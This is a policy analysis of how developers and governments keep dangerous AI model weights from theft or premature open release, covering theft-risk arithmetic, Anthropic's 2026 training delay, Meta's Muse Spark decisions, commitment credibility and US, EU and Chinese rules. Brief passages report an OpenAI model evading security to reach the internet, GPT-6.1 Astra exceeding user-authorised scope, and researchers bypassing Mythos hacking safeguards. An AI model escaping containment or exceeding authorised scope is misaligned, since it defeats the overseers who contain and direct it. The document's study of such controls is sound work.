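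| Yearly chance of theft | Still secret after two years | Still secret after five years | Attacks that withholding prevents, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 228 |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 216 |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 172 |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 130 |

At 30%, the model is slightly more likely than not to leak within two years, yet withholding it still prevents 172 attacks on average, or 72% of the total, because even a model that leaks after 15 months is out of attackers' reach until then. Publishing it because it might leak anyway would make the harm immediate and certain.

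If most thieves kept the weights to themselves, the yearly chance of a public leak might be only 10%, and withholding would prevent 216 attacks. The 216 figure doesn't account for whatever the thieves did with their own copies.

The yearly chance of theft will probably change. It might fall as the developer improves its defences or as a newer model becomes a more attractive target, or rise as AI makes hackers more capable. To have an 80% chance of keeping a model secret for two years, a developer has to hold the yearly chance to about 11% on average, possibly against a state that will keep trying.

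### When is theft a reason not to train a model?

Because thieves can take the weights of any model that exists, a high risk of theft can be a reason not to train one.

Suppose that offering hosted access to a dangerous model for two years would do 8 units of good, and that a theft at any point would do 50 units of harm. With a 30% yearly chance of theft, the chance of a theft within two years is 51%, so the expected harm is 25.5 units. Here are the developer's options:

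| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights | −50 |
| Train the model, offer hosted access and withhold the weights | −17.5 |
| Don't train the model | 0 |

Withholding the weights is much better than publishing them, but not training the model is better still. Training is worthwhile only if the chance of theft over the two years is below 16%, which is a little over 8% a year. A developer that can't keep the risk that low should improve its security first.

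The example is simplified. A late theft does less harm than an early one, and a theft by a state might do more or less harm than a public leak. Declining to train the model prevents less harm if a rival with worse security is about to train an equally dangerous one. Some models would do far more than 8 units of good, for instance by helping to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

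For the same reason, a developer should strengthen its security before training starts rather than shortly before launch. The weights are worth stealing as soon as they are useful, even if the developer has not yet offered the model to anyone.

### The delays of late 2026

Anthropic acted on this reasoning in late 2026. On 19 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the company had disclosed, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it delayed training a new model to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft.

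Amodei gave more details on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others.

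According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He also said that Anthropic might extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. The pause is only partial. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

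Six weeks is a long delay for a company whose American rivals are often within a few months of it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the new measures reduce the chance of theft. If they cut the yearly chance from 30% to 15%, the chance of going two years without a theft would rise from 49% to 72%.

程 describes OpenAI as slowing down for the same reasons that week, but OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, also dated 30 November, instead proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

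The pause that OpenAI cited in its statement dated from September. Lotz reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. That incident wasn't a theft of weights, but it matters for weight security. Most of RAND's levels concern human attackers, and a developer also has to stop the model from getting past the same barriers from the inside.

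### Can outsiders inspect a model that nobody may copy?

Good security means giving fewer people access to the weights, but outside researchers need access to check whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic has tried to reconcile these aims by bringing evaluators into the company. METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have "employee-like access" to its models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

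The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the arrangement but thinks AI companies are giving evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company is refusing access to prevent theft or to avoid criticism.

Secure access might satisfy both needs. RAND notes that most work with a model doesn't require the ability to read all of its weights. A researcher could send an experiment to the developer's machines, fine-tune the model there, study what happens inside it, and take away only the results, as in the sandbox that *Beyond the Binary* proposes.

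A limit on outgoing data that would stop a thief from taking the weights would also stop a researcher from taking home detailed recordings of a model's internal workings. For each token, Llama 3.1 405B produces 16,384 numbers at each of 126 layers, which take up about 2 megabytes if stored at one byte each. Recording them for a long novel of 200,000 tokens would produce about 413 gigabytes, slightly more than the weights themselves. The developer would therefore have to provide enough computing power and software to run the analysis inside the secure system.

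Researchers would also depend on the developer's goodwill, since the developer could watch their work or end their access. Keeping a second copy at a government testing institute would give them more independence but create another target for theft. If each site had an independent 10% chance of theft each year, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be 19%. The institute would therefore need security at least as good as the developer's.

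Outsiders should also test the security itself. A developer could hire experts to try to steal a decoy file as large as the real weights, then publish which of RAND's attacker types they imitated and whether they succeeded. It could keep the details of any weakness private until it had fixed the problem. Mathur reports that the law Amodei proposes would make companies assess their security before training a new frontier model and let regulators block the training if the risk was unacceptable.

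## Can an open-weight developer be relied on to stop?

Good security can keep thieves from taking a model's weights, but the developer can still publish them. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's promises to judge whether it will withhold a dangerous model.

A conditional commitment is a promise to withhold the weights if a stated test gives a stated result. For example, a developer might promise not to publish any model that takes over five or more of twenty simulated company networks after testers have removed its refusals. DeepSeek's rule for its most capable models has the opposite default, so the company withholds the weights unless its analysis shows a margin of safety.

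### Why such promises are hard to believe

A developer gives up almost nothing by promising to withhold weights while all its models are far below the threshold. Keeping that promise becomes hard when the developer has paid to train a strong model and its rivals are about to release theirs.

Open release can bring users, reputation and influence. NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model* explains that Meta, unlike Microsoft and Google, had no large cloud business through which to sell AI in 2024. It hoped other companies would build on its free Llama models, giving it the kind of influence Google has over phones through Android. Chinese developers also risk losing official favour if they stop. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, government support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models.

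But withholding can also be profitable. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a permissive licence, which let cloud companies sell access to it without DeepSeek's involvement. According to Inc. Russia, business customers might depend more on DeepSeek's own cloud service if it kept its best models closed. A developer in that position might keep its promise for commercial reasons, and we would learn little about what it would do if keeping it were costly.

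Suppose that publishing a model that failed its test would be worth $200 million to the developer, and that getting caught would cost it $500 million in fines and lost business. If outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering the failed test, the expected cost of breaking the promise is $150 million, so breaking it pays. If they have a 90% chance, the expected cost is $450 million, and keeping the promise pays. With d for the chance of discovery, C for the cost if discovered and G for the gain from release, a developer that cares only about money will keep its promise when:

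d × C > G

Many developers also care about the harm, but outsiders can't easily measure how much.

### What would make a promise checkable?

If the threshold is public, outsiders know which result should stop a release, and an outside test makes it harder for the developer to overlook that result. A named decision-maker gives them someone to hold responsible. Notice of changes keeps a developer from quietly dropping the promise just before it would apply. These measures all make a breach easier to see, but only a penalty for breach gives the developer a financial reason to avoid one.

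The next table scores DeepSeek's December 2026 policy and Meta's published commitments, giving one point for each feature and half a point for a partial one. Meta's score combines its 2025 framework with later promises. Meta has since updated the framework and promised safety reports that include test results and the reasons for its deployment decisions. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that the company's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases met them.

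| Feature | DeepSeek | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Public threshold | ½: public levels, but no stated size for the safety margin | ½: public danger scenarios, but no numbers |
| Outside test | ½: has commissioned one, but no reported duty to do so | ½: has used outside testers, but no reported duty to do so |
| Named decision-maker | 1: an internal ethics committee | ½: senior staff, with a promised role for the board |
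| Notice of changes | 0: the policy disappeared from its website within a day, with no reason given | ½: announced its updated framework |
| Cost for breach | 0: none reported | 0: none reported |
| Total | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

Another scorer might change either total by about half a point. The zeros in the last row matter more, because without a penalty the developer risks only its reputation. Meta's board might raise the company's score, but it may be able to review a release without being able to block it.

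### Meta's changes of position

Meta has changed its position on open weights more visibly than most developers. In a July 2024 memo, Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer than closed ones. He thought that if everyone had similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors in check. He also said that because competition would remain intense, publishing a model would not give away a large advantage.

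By July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg was more cautious than he had been a year earlier. In a memo that month on superintelligence (AI more capable than people), he wrote that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). On an earnings call the same day, he added two reasons unrelated to safety: some models had become too large for most people to use, and publishing them might mainly help competitors. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* contrasts this with his 2024 memo, though Zuckerberg said his thinking hadn't changed much and that Meta had never published everything.

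In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its first proprietary model, and offered it only in its own products. Two months later its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said the model had set off internal alerts during development, including some about biological risks. According to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026), he explained that Meta has many ways to reduce such risks in a product, but that reducing them is much harder with an open model. Financial Express' *Alexandr Wang says Meta will offer AI health to get an edge* adds that the biological findings led directly to the decision not to publish the weights.

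Meta's test results are consistent with this. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* says that tests without safeguards could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology for either Muse Spark or the Contemplating version. Meta judged the remaining risk of the Contemplating version to be moderate or lower when the model ran with safeguards as a chat service inside Meta AI. Moderate risk was low enough for release under Meta's 2025 framework, but a downloaded copy would lack the service's safeguards. Meta, a developer known for open models, therefore had finished weights, found a possible danger and withheld them, much as a conditional commitment would require.

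Meta published an open version of Muse Spark with 816 billion weights on 15 October 2026, about six months after launching the closed original, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The news site Arab48 reports that Meta based the open version on a later model, Muse Spark 1.2, and gave it extra safety training for use outside the company's own services.

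Press accounts of the release do not explain whether Meta had since ruled out the high biological risk. Extra training might only have made the model refuse more requests, which a downloader can undo. Meta may also have thought the release added little risk because strong open models were already available. By Meta's own figures, the open version scored 76.4 on a programming test, compared with 85 for Kimi K3, though a programming score is poor evidence about biology. Ruling out the high risk or adding little to existing risk could each have made the decision sound. But outsiders would need the biology results for the open version, with its refusals removed, to tell whether Meta satisfied its original condition or set it aside.

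### Was it safety or commerce?

TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Wang said Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for both security and performance reasons. Meta wants to keep its stronger model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

Both explanations fit most of what Meta did, since a company would keep its most capable model closed whether it worried about danger or wanted to sell something its rivals couldn't copy. The timing of the October release fits the commercial explanation slightly better, because Meta published Muse Spark only days after launching a stronger model. Zuckerberg's worry about helping competitors also came many months before the biological alerts became public. The Decoder's *Meta plans to open-source parts of its new AI models* reported in April that Meta would review safety before publishing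 anything, but had already planned to keep the largest models closed.

The licence for the open version also protects Meta's business. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, any company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model. This requirement may keep a cloud company from competing with Meta, but it won't stop someone who wants to build a weapon.

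Commercial motives can't fully explain why Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April, because a company that wanted only an excuse would have had little reason to publish an unflattering biology result. Most likely, safety and commerce both favoured keeping it closed. Meta's record therefore doesn't show what it would do if the two conflicted, which is when a promise matters most. Zuckerberg's August essay is a reason to doubt that Meta would choose safety. He wrote that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership. He also told Axios that he worried more about centralised control of AI than about any of the specific risks other people discuss.

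Meta has also avoided committing itself in advance, which keeps its options open but gives outsiders no promise to check. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It did not say at the launch of Muse Wonder in October either (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

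### What closed developers' promises show

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed DeepSeek and Mistral, which both publish open weights. If competitive pressure can lead the company with the best grade to abandon a promise, open-weight developers are probably vulnerable to it too.

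The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's pledge concerned development. A company that stops training may fall behind its rivals, but one that withholds only the weights can keep training and sell hosted access, so its promise should be easier to keep. Breaking a promise about weights also does more lasting damage, whereas Anthropic could restore its pledge at any time. Anthropic still showed restraint after dropping the pledge, delaying the training of its next model that November although no such promise required it to.

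OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal safety tests in which it did not reliably stay within the scope its users authorised. A developer can therefore stop even after it has built a model and planned its release.

But customers don't want a model that goes beyond its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. An open-weight developer might find that its model follows instructions perfectly and is extremely good at breaking into networks. Many customers would still want that model, and rivals might already be publishing similar ones. OpenAI's decision to wait is weak evidence of what that developer would do.

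### Can outsiders see the results?

A promise that depends on a test is hard to check if nobody outside the company sees the result. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* confirms SemiAnalysis's count that 31 of 857 Chinese models had published safety test results, and adds that only nine (1.1%) had them at or before launch. The second figure matters more for open weights, because a result published after the weights are released comes too late to stop the release.

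The count goes back to 2021 and covers 741 product models and 116 research models, including many old or small ones that were unlikely to be dangerous. SemiAnalysis counted versions and sizes separately and did not apply a main model's results to its variants, which lowers the percentage for a company that releases many versions. It also gave no comparable figure for American companies. The count therefore can't show whether Chinese developers are less careful than American ones.

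A developer may test its models without publishing the results. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had tested its models for severe risks without announcing the findings. Private tests may help the company make a better decision, but outsiders can't use them to judge whether it kept a promise.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model alongside public tests of dangerous abilities covering cyberattack, biology and loss of control. That November, Concordia AI's assessment of a DeepSeek model covered all three, so disclosure can improve quickly when a developer wants it to.

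### Ways to make a promise bind

Outside evaluators raise the chance of discovery, but only if they can test a model before its weights are public. Fangcun AI took no money, computing power or special access from DeepSeek when it tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. This made it independent, but it had to use the public API, and The Straits Times reports that it finished testing eight days after the model's release. An evaluator with early access and a guaranteed right to publish could warn people before the weights are released. Uninvited testers would also have a chance to do so if the developer hosted the model before publishing its weights.

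Evaluators also need some say over the threshold, or the developer can choose one that its model will pass. Newman and colleagues want independent bodies to help set thresholds as well as check them, as they do for food and medicines. They doubt that industry groups can do this, because the leading developers provide nearly all their funding. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* similarly objects that a closed developer assesses its own work and then makes the final decision.

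A legal duty can supply the missing penalty. TechCentral.ie reports that the European Commission can fine an AI developer up to 3% of its global turnover, which is $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. With a 90% chance of discovery, the expected fine would be $270 million, more than the $200 million gain in the earlier example. For a company with a turnover of $500 million, the largest fine would be only $15 million. A small developer with an unusually strong model might gain far more than that from publishing it.

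A contract could set a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from publishing. The developer could deposit money with a third party and lose it if it published a model that an agreed evaluator had failed. If the developer stood to gain $200 million and the chance of discovery were 90%, the deposit would have to exceed about $222 million to deter it. Few developers would volunteer that much, but investors or large customers could demand it. The contract would need to name somebody who has both the right and a reason to enforce it. A licence for the weights can't impose this penalty because it binds the people who download the model, not the developer.

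Developers could also make their promises depend on what other developers do. One might promise to withhold a dangerous model unless a rival publishes an equivalent one. This would be easier to keep because the developer would not lose customers by withholding a model when an equivalent was already public. Anthropic's revised position is somewhat like this. A developer might use any release by a rival as an excuse, so an outside evaluator should have to confirm that the rival's model is equivalent. Another option is an agreement that takes effect only when, say, five of the six leading open-weight developers have signed. Each could then sign without fear of being the only one to stop, though competition law might be an obstacle.

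### What if the evidence changes?

A binding promise can force a developer to follow a rule it has good reason to think is wrong. Suppose a developer promises in 2026 to withhold any model that outscores experts on a written biology test, and a large laboratory trial later shows that such models give novices almost no help. Keeping the promise would deny people useful models without making anybody safer. Evidence can also show that a threshold is too loose, and a developer shouldn't have to publish a dangerous model because it fell below an outdated threshold.

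Binding the developer to a procedure for changing the threshold would answer this objection. The developer could tighten the threshold at any time. Before loosening it, the developer would have to give 90 days' notice, publish its reasons and get an outside evaluator's agreement. Any model whose training had already begun would stay under the old threshold unless the evaluator approved an exception. In the biology example, the developer could use the trial to justify a change, and the worst result would be some delay in releasing a harmless model.

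The procedure should also separate two reasons for loosening a threshold. A developer may have learned that its test exaggerates the danger, or it may have found that keeping its promise is more burdensome than it expected. The laboratory trial is evidence that the test exaggerates the danger. Losing customers to a rival is not evidence about the danger, and it justifies a change only if the rival's release means that withholding would no longer prevent much harm.

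## How do governments watch open models, and who should decide?

In July 2024 NTIA, the American telecommunications agency, advised the White House not to restrict open weights for the time being. It thought the evidence was too thin to justify restrictions, but also too thin to rule them out for later models. It therefore proposed a monitoring cycle with three steps:

1. Collect evidence about open and closed models through research, audits and tests.
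2. Evaluate the evidence against thresholds, so that officials know in advance which findings should change the policy.
3. Act on the result, if necessary by restricting access to the weights of future models.

NTIA considered only marginal risk, which it measured against closed models, existing tools such as search engines, and the open models people could already download. It warned that the existence of unsafe models did not make it wise to publish another that was equally unsafe.

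It also pointed out that monitoring might produce the evidence for restricting a model only after people had copied it, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. To avoid this, officials have to test models before release or use today's closed models to forecast what open ones will soon be able to do.

The United States now collects some of this evidence through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. But it does not appear to have announced any threshold for restricting open weights, or a regular procedure for doing so.

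### How American policy changed

President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. A few weeks later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, suggested that the United States should export open-weight models rather than ban them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

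The plan kept part of the monitoring but directed it at China. It called for the government to evaluate the national security risks of Chinese frontier models. Remler found that the Commerce Department had published only three such assessments by June 2026. Each came out weeks or months after the model's release, although the technical work was already finished.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access to frontier models. Tech Brew reported that the resulting framework apparently left out open-weight models. The omission seems to apply to open models in general, both Chinese and American.

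The US government still tests Chinese open models. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and GLM-5.2 in July, and it tested Kimi K3 with the UK's institute before Moonshot published the weights. But because their developers are outside the framework, the government has no agreed opportunity to ask for changes before a release. A Chinese company might decline an invitation to join anyway, since the framework is voluntary.

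In July, American officials who wanted to act against Chinese open models suggested sanctions and export controls, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reported in September that the ideas under discussion included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". In October, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) still described American sanctions as a possibility.

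Members of Congress have proposed at least three relevant bills:

- The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that CAISI would evaluate models and monitor progress, but its standards would be voluntary.
- A House bill of July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Such a power could stop a hosted service but not the copies of an open model.
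- The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries.

The third bill advanced in Congress on 1 September, according to Global Times' *GT Voice* and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill is still well short of becoming law, which requires the approval of both chambers and normally the president's signature. According to Global Times, a Chinese state-run paper, it would warn people about foreign models but would not set a test that models must pass before release.

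### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the companies are based, and reduces those duties for open-source models. It doesn't require developers to get permission before publishing weights.

The developer of an open-source model does not have to prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and share them freely. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to get a separate agreement. Meta's open version of Muse Spark probably fails this condition, since larger companies need Meta's agreement to sell access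 to it.

A model loses the exemption if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the line. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to:

- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave
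- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and other security breaches.

For an open model, the last duty matters only until release.

The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers models that a 10²⁶ threshold would miss. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But DeepSeek V3, which uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, needed only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its training compute alone would therefore not have disqualified it from the exemption.

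The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

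These powers are strong, but most take effect too late to keep dangerous weights private. The duty to assess and reduce risks offers the best chance of prevention, if the Commission enforces it before a release. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also promised to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but Meta declined to sign in 2025.

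### What can a market restriction do after publication?

A developer that must recall an open model can close its own service and delete the download page. A government can also forbid companies in its territory to host the model or build it into their products. Such a ban would make the largest models harder to use, because many people can run them only on rented machines. It could also keep a suspect model out of hospitals and power companies, and losing customers might make the developer more careful next time.

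Market restrictions don't stop a criminal who already has the file and suitable hardware. They mainly burden legitimate users, and there are many of them. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Market restrictions are therefore more useful as a threat before a model is published than as a remedy afterward.

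### What does China require?

The Chinese government supports open release but tries to track the most capable technology that leaves the country. In a statement reproduced by IT之家, the Ministry of Commerce said it wanted to keep AI under human control and encourage open-source development.

China's cybersecurity standards committee published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Version 2.0 had responded to the worldwide spread of open models, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Korean site OhmyNews reports that the new version adds separate categories for AI agents and for threats to network security, including autonomous cyberattacks, and stresses the safety of the open-source ecosystem.

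The framework has no legal force and sets no deadline for compliance, but China's internet regulator uses the framework's categories in safety assessments and when registering AI services. Remler notes that developers of public-facing AI products must pass an assessment before deployment, though he regards the system as a tool for political control rather than safety in the Western sense. A company that only publishes weights may not be offering such a product, so the assessment is a less reliable check on open releases.

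#### The proposed export rules

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. A company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a large model that met any one of three criteria:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- at least two trillion weights
- a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

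ChinaTalk found that, by 20 October, no released Chinese model was known to have reached the compute threshold, but four, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion weights. A developer could avoid the size criterion by building a slightly smaller model. The top-ten criterion is broader, because many organisations publish rankings and a high place in a narrow one might be enough to meet it.

These criteria do not measure danger. Under the ministry's proposal, a developer that wants to publish its weights would get an automatic licence almost at once. Hosted access from China would need no licence, and neither would technology already in the public domain. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect.

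The proposed ban on exporting AI attack tools, which covers some technology for generating malicious code, comes closer to a capability threshold for withholding weights. Prohibited technology does not qualify for the automatic licences available for restricted technology. So if the final rule treats publication as an export, a developer could not lawfully publish the weights of a model covered by the ban.

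#### A duty before open release

The licensing rules were still a proposal on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described them. But since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies with the ministry in advance.

The duty covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives a licence for model weights as an example in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). An open licence grants the same permission to everyone, including people abroad, so the duty may well apply to open release. ChinaTalk thinks a question on the registration form about exports without a contract may refer to open-sourcing. In November, the law firm Akin wrote in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that it was still unsettled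 which activities required registration.

A cautious developer would therefore register a covered model before publishing it. Registration gives the ministry information and perhaps time to object, but it doesn't require the developer to show that the model is safe.

### Where can export controls work?

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they are public, but export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. In practice, a government has to act on something a company still controls, such as unpublished weights, a hosted service or the chips needed to train the next model.

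Publishing a model's weights can exempt them from export controls. The US rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule excluded published models. A developer therefore needed a licence to send unpublished weights to a foreign customer, but not to post them publicly online.

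The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May of that year. ChinaTalk describes it as rescinded, while Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says the department is not enforcing it. Either way, the rule does not restrict open weights.

Export controls had a much greater effect in June 2026, when they were applied to models whose weights were still private. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that limited the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off worldwide. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

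The letter worked because Anthropic still controlled access to the models, but the letter's legal basis is uncertain. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as novel the department's claims that a model is a controlled item and that access to it is an export.

Export controls are also badly suited to open release because they distinguish between domestic and foreign users. According to the policy site Just Security, a developer would have to check who its users were, which would end open access while doing little to prevent misuse by Americans. American controls have little direct effect on a Chinese company that publishes weights it trained in China, though controls on chips may delay the training.

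### Official assessments within 72 hours

Even if the United States can't stop the release of a Chinese model, it can quickly warn people about it. Remler proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese AI system within 72 hours of its release.

A three-day assessment is worth trying, but most of the tests that matter take longer. Evaluators could run automated tests of hacking and scientific knowledge, check how easily the model's refusals can be removed, and compare the results with those of earlier models. They could not repeat the eight-week laboratory trial, and would have little time for serious worst-case fine-tuning. The department should publish a preliminary assessment, state which tests it has not finished, and update it later. Otherwise people might take the absence of a quick warning as evidence of safety.

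The proposal would work best when a developer offers hosted access before releasing the weights. Kimi K3 went online on 16 July and its weights came out 11 days later. An assessment within 72 hours of the launch would have given software companies and Moonshot about eight days to consider the results before anyone could download the model. If the weights come out on the first day, the assessment can still help defenders, but it comes too late to affect the decision to publish.

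Remler also wants a classified testing programme at the Department of Energy and monthly meetings with allies. Classified tests could examine dangers that are unsafe to describe in public. But people outside the government would have to trust the result, so the public assessment should include how serious the danger is and how confident the testers are.

### Who should have the final say?

A warning leaves the decision with the developer. The table compares the developer with four other candidates for final authority.

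| Who decides | Information | Conflicts of interest | Speed | Legal power | Accountability to people abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best | Strong | Days | Can publish or withhold its own model | Little beyond customers and reputation |
| Internal committee | Nearly as good | Somewhat weaker | Days or weeks | Whatever the company allows | Little |
| Independent evaluator | Good if it gets the weights | Depends on who pays and chooses it | Usually weeks | None without a contract or law | Limited, but it can publish findings for everyone |
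| National regulator | Good if it can demand access and has expert staff | Political and industrial aims | Days in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months | Strong at home, weak abroad | Weak |
| International body | Depends on what members share | Rivalry between members | Probably slowest | Whatever a treaty grants | Broadest |

#### The developer and its committee

The developer knows the most about its model because it has the training data, earlier versions and failed tests, and it can act the same day. But it also gains from publishing the weights and bears only a small part of any harm. An internal committee such as DeepSeek's can make the company consider objections it might otherwise ignore, but members who depend on the company are poorly placed to overrule it.

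Neither conflict matters when a developer decides to withhold a model. It should be free to do so even if everyone else thinks the model is safe. Outside authority is needed when a developer wants to publish a model that might cause very serious harm.

#### An independent evaluator

An evaluator with no stake in the release is better placed to judge whether the model has passed a threshold. It needs early access to the weights and payment that doesn't depend on its findings. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the evaluators itself, so that no company could choose a lenient one.

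A second opinion also catches mistakes. Suppose the developer and the evaluator would each wrongly approve 10% of dangerous models and wrongly reject 10% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. If both must approve a release, 1% of dangerous models and 81% of safe ones are released. Adding a regulator with the same error rates, also independent, reduces these figures to 0.1% and about 73%. The extra protection is worthwhile for a model that might help start a pandemic, but not for every small language model. If all three rely on the same flawed test, the extra approvals add no protection.

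Evaluators are good at measuring a danger, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it the public should accept. That is a political judgement, and it should come from a body that citizens can hold accountable.

#### A national regulator

A regulator can demand evidence, stop a release and punish a company that goes ahead anyway. These domestic powers are the main reason to give it the final say over the most dangerous models. But it may also favour its own country's companies or use safety as a reason to punish foreign rivals. In July, American officials discussed restricting Chinese models, partly in response to alleged distillation, which is a separate issue from whether a model is too dangerous to publish.

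The June order against Anthropic shows that a regulator can act quickly, but also that giving it unlimited discretion is dangerous, because a company cannot prepare for a threshold that officials reveal only when they enforce it. The Commerce Department acted through an unpublished letter, and National Law Review reports that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official record of rules and notices.

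The First Amendment may also limit what US regulators can do. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People can hardly read weights, however, and courts might treat them more like a machine than a text.

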